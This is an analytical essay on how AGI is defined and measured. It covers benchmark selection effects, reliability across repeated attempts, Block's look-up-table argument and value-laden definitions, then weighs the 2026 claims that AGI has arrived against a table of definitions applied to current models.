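A much lower score on a related test suggests that a model's training may have been too specific, as with Claude Opus 5's weaker gains on Witness. It isn't proof, because the related test may be harder. Testers can get better evidence by checking whether people, or other models that do equally well on the original test, also score lower on the related one.

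### Which tasks, and which people

Designers who want a difficult benchmark often choose questions that current models get wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected expert-level academic questions this way. Models' low scores at launch were therefore partly a result of this selection, and were a poor guide to how often models fail at academic questions in general.

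Choosing questions this way also tends to select ones with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A physicist who answered all 99 correctly would therefore score about 84%. Scale AI, one of the exam's developers, warns on its launch page, *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, that even high accuracy would not by itself suggest AGI.

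A test made up of easy tasks can overstate a model's ability. Epoch AI notes that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, in under an hour. Only three of the 500 tasks were estimated to take more than four hours. A model could pass nearly all of them and still be unable to run a month-long project.

The choice of people matters just as much. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* tested models on visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. GPT-5.5 solved nine of 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved three, while the human average, based on three people, was 96.1%. If half of all adults failed a particular task, three randomly chosen adults would still all pass it one time in eight. The study is good evidence that some people far outperform those models on these tasks, but weak evidence about how a typical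 adult would do.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on one attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark released in November, also measures whether models succeed consistently. Its 544 questions are easy for most people and come in families of four. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

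The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the related questions in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. The questions came from starting prompts that at least one model had answered wrongly, so these scores don't estimate how often models fail at easy questions in general. People make careless mistakes too, so 86% is below human level only if people do better under the same conditions.

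Small error rates matter because many jobs involve a long series of steps. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake is 0.97²⁰, or 54%.

| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 54% | 22% | 5% |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Errors are often not independent, and a system can sometimes notice and correct them. If the 97% system corrected half its mistakes, it would in effect get 98.5% of steps right and complete 20 steps 74% of the time. If all its mistakes came from reading pictures, it might do a job without pictures perfectly. The calculation therefore shows the risk in long tasks, as does the drop in METR's time horizons when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%, but it can't predict the result for a particular job.

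Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that the accuracy of AI agents rose steadily over 24 months while their overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on highly structured tasks but barely on open-ended ones. By contrast, Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on its easy questions over six months. The two findings are compatible because an agent has far fewer chances to go wrong on a single short question than on an open-ended task.

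### Ned Block's table of answers

Better testing could reduce all of these problems. But in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block used his look-up table to argue that conversation would not be a sufficient test of intelligence even if testers made no mistakes. Programmers would fill the table with every sensible conversation that could be typed in an hour. After each message from the judge, the machine would find a conversation that matches the exchange so far and print its next line. It would pass any conversation test up to an hour long. Block concluded that the only intelligence involved is the programmers', and that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

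One reply is that nobody could build the table. English is predictable enough that each additional character roughly doubles the number of plausible messages. If the judge types only 500 characters, the table needs about 2⁵⁰⁰ entries, or 10¹⁵⁰, whereas the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block anticipated this reply: he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and even a machine that nobody could build can be a counterexample to a definition.

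The reply works much better as a defense of AGI tests, because testers only have to deal with machines that can exist. A real machine that handles a wide range of fresh questions can't have stored all the answers, so it must be working many of them out from something far smaller than Block's table. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber developed this argument in 2007, proposing that a pass should count as proof of intelligence if the machine's size is limited. The argument depends on the questions being fresh. If a test is small and public, a machine can pass it with a small version of the table, which is what a model uses when it recites a software fix from memory.

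Defenders of functional definitions also say that performance on fresh tasks is the only public evidence of intelligence. They point out that we judge colleagues by what they do, without examining their brains. This is mostly right, but we also know that our colleagues have brains like ours, so we can generalize more safely from a few observations of them than from a few observations of a machine. Some evidence about how models work is also public. GPT-5.2's written reasoning, for example, helped OpenAI discover that the model was using leaked knowledge, because in it the model recalled when a software project had introduced a certain feature. A functional definition can let testers use such evidence to establish whether a task was new to the system, without requiring the system to have any particular mechanism.

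The word "functional" causes some confusion here. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) distinguishes behaviorism, which attributes understanding to anything that behaves competently, from functionalism, which requires internal states with the right organization and causal roles. A functionalist in this sense can agree with Block that the table understands nothing. Functional definitions of AGI are closer to behaviorism in what they count as evidence, but they leave open whether a system that meets them understands anything.

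### Whose values a definition contains

A valid, secret and reliable test could still measure the wrong things. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), by Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart, argues that definitions of AGI present value judgments as technical choices. OpenAI's Charter, for example, counts only economically valuable work. The paper calls for a wider range of people to help decide what future AI should be like.

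*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) argues that the term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. It also warns of "generality debt", which builds up when developers put off deciding what a system is for because it is supposed to do everything. It recommends that researchers pursue several specific goals and that more disciplines and communities help choose them.

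In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that many AI researchers treat intelligence as something that can exist apart from a body and a society, while researchers who study people and animals tend to find that it depends heavily on physical experience, emotion and culture. If the second group is right, tests taken at a keyboard may miss much of what makes human intelligence general.

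Something can be measured even when its definition rests on a value judgment. Governments make a value judgment when they decide what a household needs to avoid poverty, and statisticians can then count the households that fall short. People who would draw the line elsewhere can still accept the count. The same is possible for AGI if a definition states the value judgments it makes. Morris and colleagues, for example, explicitly ask testers to choose tasks that people value.

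Defining AGI also doesn't imply wanting it. People who think companies shouldn't build AGI need a way to tell whether it has been built at least as much as people who want the companies to succeed. A functional definition doesn't have to settle Mitchell's question about the nature of human intelligence, because meeting it depends only on whether the machine can do the tasks. Her doubt does apply to anyone who infers from keyboard tests that a machine could cope with the rest of life.

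The critics' case is strongest when applied to research goals. A hospital that needs software to read scans accurately gains nothing from knowing whether the software is AGI, and a research program that pursues the label may neglect scan reading. Nguyen suggests that debates would be clearer with separate words for the different kinds of intelligence, such as performance, reasoning and efficiency. Companies could follow this advice by announcing the specific ability they have demonstrated.

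### What a stronger test would need

Testers should write the tasks after the system's training has ended, keep them secret, and retire them after use. Tasks don't stay secret forever, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company's servers. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge this risk for the ARC puzzles they use to test such models. The tasks should be a random sample from a published description of everything the system is supposed to be able to do. Independent experts should check the answer keys before the test, when a mistake can't yet help or hurt any particular company.

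A report of a test result should describe the harness and the cost, because a model's score can change a great deal when only the harness changes, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. On ARC-AGI-2, a harness made by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but the cost per puzzle rose 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31.

Testers need to repeat each task, include reworded versions, and report separately how often a system succeeds at least once and how often it succeeds every time. They also need many different tasks. If a system passes 30 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that it fails fewer than about 10% of such tasks. To lower that limit to 1%, the system would have to pass about 300 in a row.

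For the human baseline, testers could use the representative sample and equal conditions that Burnell and colleagues propose. They should also state how many people took part, how they were recruited and how many failed or gave up. Some participants should repeat the tasks, so that testers don't hold the machine to a standard of consistency that nobody has checked in people.

The testers should publish the pass mark before anyone runs the system. It should include the required consistency, any minimum for each type of task, and a procedure for disputed answers. Otherwise, people can choose their standard after seeing the results. On Humanity's First Exam, the same models had 97% on single tries and 86% consistency, so an enthusiast could cite the first figure as human-level performance and a skeptic could cite the second as a failure.

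## Whether the systems of late 2026 meet the definitions

People have claimed that AGI has arrived since at least 2023, usually without setting a pass mark first. Their claims rely on different ideas of what AGI is, so a good objection to one may not apply to the others.

### The case that AGI has arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford made the claim in a 2023 essay, on the grounds that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still defends it, and Musser explains his reasoning. A language model learns by predicting the next word, which takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Continuing the sentence "She left the ice cream in the sun, so by noon it had", for example, requires some knowledge of heat. Agüera y Arcas therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can go on to an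 open-ended range of other tasks.

In humans, language can be separate from other abilities. Someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly, and that they can call on other programs where they are weak. This is a good defense of calling the models "general", but it doesn't show how well they do any of these tasks, and most other definitions depend on that.

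In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia defined AGI as the "ability to figure things out". This captures something customers pay for, the ability to hand over a problem without first writing out the steps. But the definition leaves open which problems a system must be able to figure out. A ten-year-old, for example, can figure out a new board game but not a tax dispute.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence. One of their arguments is that individual people aren't competent at everything either. A surgeon who can't read music is still generally intelligent, so it would be odd to disqualify a machine for a similar gap. The argument works well against definitions that require expert skill in every field, but less well for abilities that nearly every adult has. The surgeon could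 take piano lessons and remember them a week later, whereas GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories.

Greg Brockman's claim in September was more cautious than the headlines about it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize.

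In that interview, he came closest to defining AGI when he described a system that can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. He considered it a detail whether the system stores its memories in the network or in a scratchpad. This functional view conflicts with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who called such workarounds "contortions".

Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, posted "AGI has arrived" on September 6. The Free Press Journal reports that he cited four years of rapid progress in OpenAI's models and credited Nvidia's hardware. OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

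Huang had already said "I think we've achieved AGI" in March, applying the podcaster Lex Fridman's test of whether AI could create a billion-dollar company. Huang pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to keep its value (Fortune, 2026). When Huang declared AGI again within six months, he gave no test.

### What the critics dispute

Gary Marcus answered Huang's September post within hours. Forrester reports that Marcus said Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and according to Roytburg, Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang does have one, but that doesn't make the claim false. The lack of a definition is the better objection, because nobody can check the claim without one.

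Forrester in turn accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped develop the definition behind the AGI Score, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, several of which are far beyond most people. The criticism is fair, because a critic who switches to a harder test leaves readers unsure what would change his mind.

Marcus (2026) was more generous about the model itself. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he called it impressive and welcomed its use of symbolic models of the ARC-AGI-3 games, an approach he had championed for nearly a decade. He thought the robustness of this ability mattered most. He expected the model to do best where answers are easy to verify and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. METR's November findings are consistent with this, since models did much worse on work that a program can't grade.

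In reply to the *Nature* comment, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, including Marcus, argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that people later weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or paid work. But Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition already referred to replacing human intelligence in industry and war. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an original standard, then criticize definitions based only on behavior, although Legg and Hutter's is one of these.

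Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often gave the same ratings as people but used different criteria, and they remained confident when the evidence was weak, whereas people withheld judgment. Of these two differences, only the misplaced confidence matters to a functional definition, because it produces mistakes that a tester can count. The reply also plays down AI's mathematical results as solutions to isolated and sometimes obscure problems, but that is out of date because OpenAI's agents have since solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

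ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote of Astra that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. François Chollet changed his view of the pace of progress but not of the threshold. He said in Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress toward AGI. After Astra's release, he said progress had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated", as quoted in a forum discussion of the model.

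In the same discussion, the commenter intenex argued that if a harness lets a model get a near-perfect score, the combination is effectively AGI. That argument would also apply to much older systems. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5, a model from July, from 30.2% to clearing every level. Either AGI has existed since July, largely unrecognized, or a system can clear these games without general intelligence.

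Independent tests also found that Astra's gains were uneven. Live Science reports that it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, the same as its predecessor. It did worse than its predecessor on customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents. OpenAI changed several published scores after the launch. It lowered Astra's published hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) from 4.2% to 2%, then restored the original figure.

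Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy attributed the changes to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the scores improve. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offered a more innocent explanation, that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because developers are still changing the setup. He suggested that companies explain every revision.

### Adding up the feats of different systems

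On September 10 the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Society found direct evidence on Astra's reasoning, programming, computer use and professional work. It could cite only earlier GPT models for Turing's conversation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it.

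The Society also cautioned against crediting Astra with finding the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI disclosed within days of the arrival claims. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra only formalized and verified it. Abilities demonstrated by several AI systems may not all be present in any one of them.

As the number of models grows, so does the temptation to combine their best results. Someone writing a flattering profile of OpenAI's technology could cite GPT-5 for conversation, GPT-5.4 for office work, an unreleased model for a major proof and GPT-6.2 Astra for puzzle games, but no single system has produced all of those results. Testers also cannot assume that a new model can do everything its predecessors could, because Astra got worse at some tasks.

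A company could legitimately claim the models' combined abilities if it tested them as a group, but not if it only added up their separate results.

### Aguilera Briones's framework

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed DAF-AGI, a framework for judging whether a definition can settle a public claim that AGI has arrived. It sorts definitions by what they count, then rates an example of each type on five criteria.

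| What the definition counts | Can people test it? | Does it require breadth? | Does it address autonomy? | Is the comparison specific? | Is it stable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done better than people | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Paid work (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Place on a scale (Levels of AGI) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
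| Mental abilities (AGI Score) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency of learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones doesn't combine the ratings into a total, because a total would hide the differences. The ratings also apply only to one purpose. A regulator who wants an early warning might accept a vaguer definition and a few false alarms.

The "high" rating for testing Chollet's definition is too generous. Aguilera Briones gives this rating because the ARC-AGI benchmarks are concrete. But ARC Prize itself denies that a perfect score shows that a system meets the definition, so the rating fits the benchmarks better than the definition.

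The second part of the framework, an audit of authority, records who wrote the threshold, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met the threshold, who can check or appeal the decision, and who may revise the threshold. A financial interest makes outside checks more important, though it doesn't invalidate a definition. OpenAI, for example, wrote the definition in its Charter, controls any revision, and gains prestige if people believe it has met that definition.

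The same questions apply to skeptics. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that publishes its methods, but it designs the benchmarks and decides when to replace them. Marcus has a bet on the outcome, though the money goes to charity.

Aguilera Briones's own trial tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks. The claim passed only under a definition that counts completed tasks. The trial had one scorer and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, but the method is still useful with newer evidence because it requires people to settle on a definition before looking at the results.

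### The definitions applied to the models of November and December 2026

The strongest public models are now Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 series. In the table, "not tested" means nobody has published the necessary test for these models, and "cannot be tested" means the definition has no usable score or pass mark.

| Definition | What it requires | Latest evidence | Verdict |
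|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | An open-ended range of tasks, at any level | GPT-6.2 Astra learns new games and controls a simulated robot (November 2026) | Met |
| Turing's game | Judges can't reliably tell the machine from a person | Judges chose GPT-5, playing a persona, as the human in 59% of 15-minute games | Met, by earlier models |
| OpenAI's Charter | Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | Six models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees (November 2026) | Not met |
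| Nilsson's employment test | The jobs that people ordinarily do | Nine models racked five dishes in 90 simulated attempts (November 2026) | Not met |
| Fridman's company test | Start a company and grow it to $1 billion | No known example | Not met |
| Marcus-Brundage tasks | Eight of ten difficult tasks | One or two for GPT-6 Astra, by Marcus's count (September 2026) | Not met |
| Metaculus question | One system that passes four tests, including building a model car | No published pass | Not met |
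| Chollet's definition | Acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider adapter (November 2026) | Not tested |
| Chollet's 2024 criterion | Nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI | The five best models were consistently right on 86% of Google's easy questions (November 2026) | Not tested |
| Legg's minimal AGI | What people can typically do, with no failure found in months of searching | No published search | Not tested |
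| Competent AGI (Google DeepMind) | The median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | GPT-5.4 won or tied 83% of GDPval comparisons (March 2026) | Not tested |
| AGI Score | 100% across ten mental abilities | GPT-5 scored 57% (2025) | Not tested |
| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | Learn and do an unannounced remote job as well as a skilled person | No published trial | Not tested |
| Hassabis's relativity test | Find general relativity from what people knew in 1911 | No published attempt by a leading model | Not tested |
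| Patchwork AGI | A network that does what people routinely do, though no member can | About 10,000 agents solved Navier–Stokes (September 2026) | Not tested |
| Universal intelligence | High expected reward across all computable environments | Nobody can compute the score | Cannot be tested |
| Wang's definition | Adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources | No scoring rule | Cannot be tested |
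| Sequoia's definition | Figure things out | No pass mark | Cannot be tested |

Current models clearly meet the definition that requires only breadth, because people can give one model almost any task and get a relevant attempt. The models of 2023 met it too. When GPT-5 played Turing's imitation game, judges couldn't reliably pick out the person. No comparable trial of the November models has appeared, but GPT-5's result already shows that a machine can pass. Systems met both standards before Astra, so neither standard is a reason to date AGI to September 2026.

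The models don't meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter, even if "work" means only work on a computer. None of the six models that Epoch AI tried met the company's standard for employees. One employer's tasks are a small sample, but a claim to outperform people at *most* work needs strong evidence, and there is none for physical jobs. Nilsson's test is easier because it requires only acceptable work. But it still includes jobs such as cooking and cleaning, and the models are a long way from doing those because they can't yet load a simulated dishwasher.

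Nobody has identified a company that an AI started and built to the value Fridman's test requires. An unreleased model found the Navier–Stokes proof, which might seem to count as a great discovery for the Marcus-Brundage tasks, but a public model would still need to complete seven other tasks. Nobody has reported a system that passes all four parts of the Metaculus question, and the published Turing tests are easier than the one it requires.

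The perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence of an ability to learn small puzzle games. ARC Prize lists Google's and Anthropic's best models close behind, so strong results aren't limited to one company. But Chollet's definition covers *any* skill a human can acquire, and nobody has measured how efficiently these models learn a trade or a new job over several months. One clear failure to learn such a skill efficiently would change the verdict to "not met".

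Chollet's 2024 criterion and Legg's minimal AGI both depend on a search for tasks that are easy for people but that AI can't do. In July such tasks were easy to find, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 failed most of a set of visual puzzles that three people nearly always solved. Newer models may do better. The best models answered Google's easy questions inconsistently, but this may not be a failure, since there is no human consistency score to compare them with. Legg's version also requires a team to search for months, and no team has reported doing so.

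Of the human-level standards, current models seem most likely to meet Google DeepMind's Competent level. GPT-5.4's results on office tasks are some evidence for this, and a Forrester headline about Astra used the phrase "just barely competent". But DeepMind has never listed the tasks or the share a system must pass, so testers would have to agree on both before they could apply the standard.

Current models would almost certainly beat GPT-5's AGI Score, but nobody has published their scores. Their results on memory storage are less certain. OpenAI says that Astra can keep notes in Codex, the company's coding tool, and search earlier parts of a long session. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding details in texts of up to a million tokens. These abilities might earn some marks for recall, but they don't show that the model would remember a correction three weeks later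 and apply it in a different job.

Ng's test would be fairly cheap to run, so it is surprising that no one has published a trial. Hassabis's test needs a large model trained only on old texts, and the existing historical models are small. The Navier–Stokes agents worked on famous mathematical problems rather than the range of things people routinely do. They were also copies of one powerful model, not a patchwork.

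Better experiments wouldn't settle whether a system meets the definitions in the last three rows. Universal intelligence depends on a quantity that no program can compute, and Legg and Hutter set no threshold for AGI. Wang's definition doesn't specify how much adaptation is enough. Sequoia's phrase would become testable if the firm specified what a system has to figure out and how often it has to succeed.

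### Disagreements about facts and disagreements about definitions

Agüera y Arcas and Joscha Bach largely agree about what language models do. Bach objects that the models need far more text than any person reads. Agüera y Arcas doesn't deny this, but he doesn't count the ability to learn from less data as part of being general. No experiment could settle this dispute, because they disagree about what "general" should mean.

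Several other disputes are of the same kind. ARC Prize and OpenAI both accept that Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. People disagree about whether the software that preserves a model's reasoning is part of the system being judged. They also have to choose whether physical work counts, whether great strengths can make up for a missing ability, and whether a group can qualify.

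Marcus's prediction about open-ended work is a factual claim that testers could check. They could give GPT-6.2 Astra and a person of median skill the same varied job for three months and count the failures. A trial like this could also show whether the model remembers what it learns. Whether the ARC-AGI-3 games were new to the models is a factual question too, but outsiders can't answer it unless the companies disclose more about their training data.

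Some objections are about where to set the threshold, even though they sound factual. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster. That would count against a claim of superintelligence, but a machine that could do everything Goertzel can would easily pass most tests of human-level ability. His other objection, that Astra lacks a creative spark, matters more, but testers would first need to agree on what would show one.

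Supporters of the arrival claims can also argue that the stricter definitions test the wrong things, and that a poor memory or a weakness at puzzles shouldn't disqualify a system that can handle most of an educated person's job. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument for *choosing* a definition, but wants people to make it openly and declare what they stand to gain. OpenAI could start by stating whether it still uses the Charter's definition. If it does, the evidence from offices and simulated kitchens contradicts Brockman's belief that the company has reached AGI. Otherwise, the company should publish its current definition.
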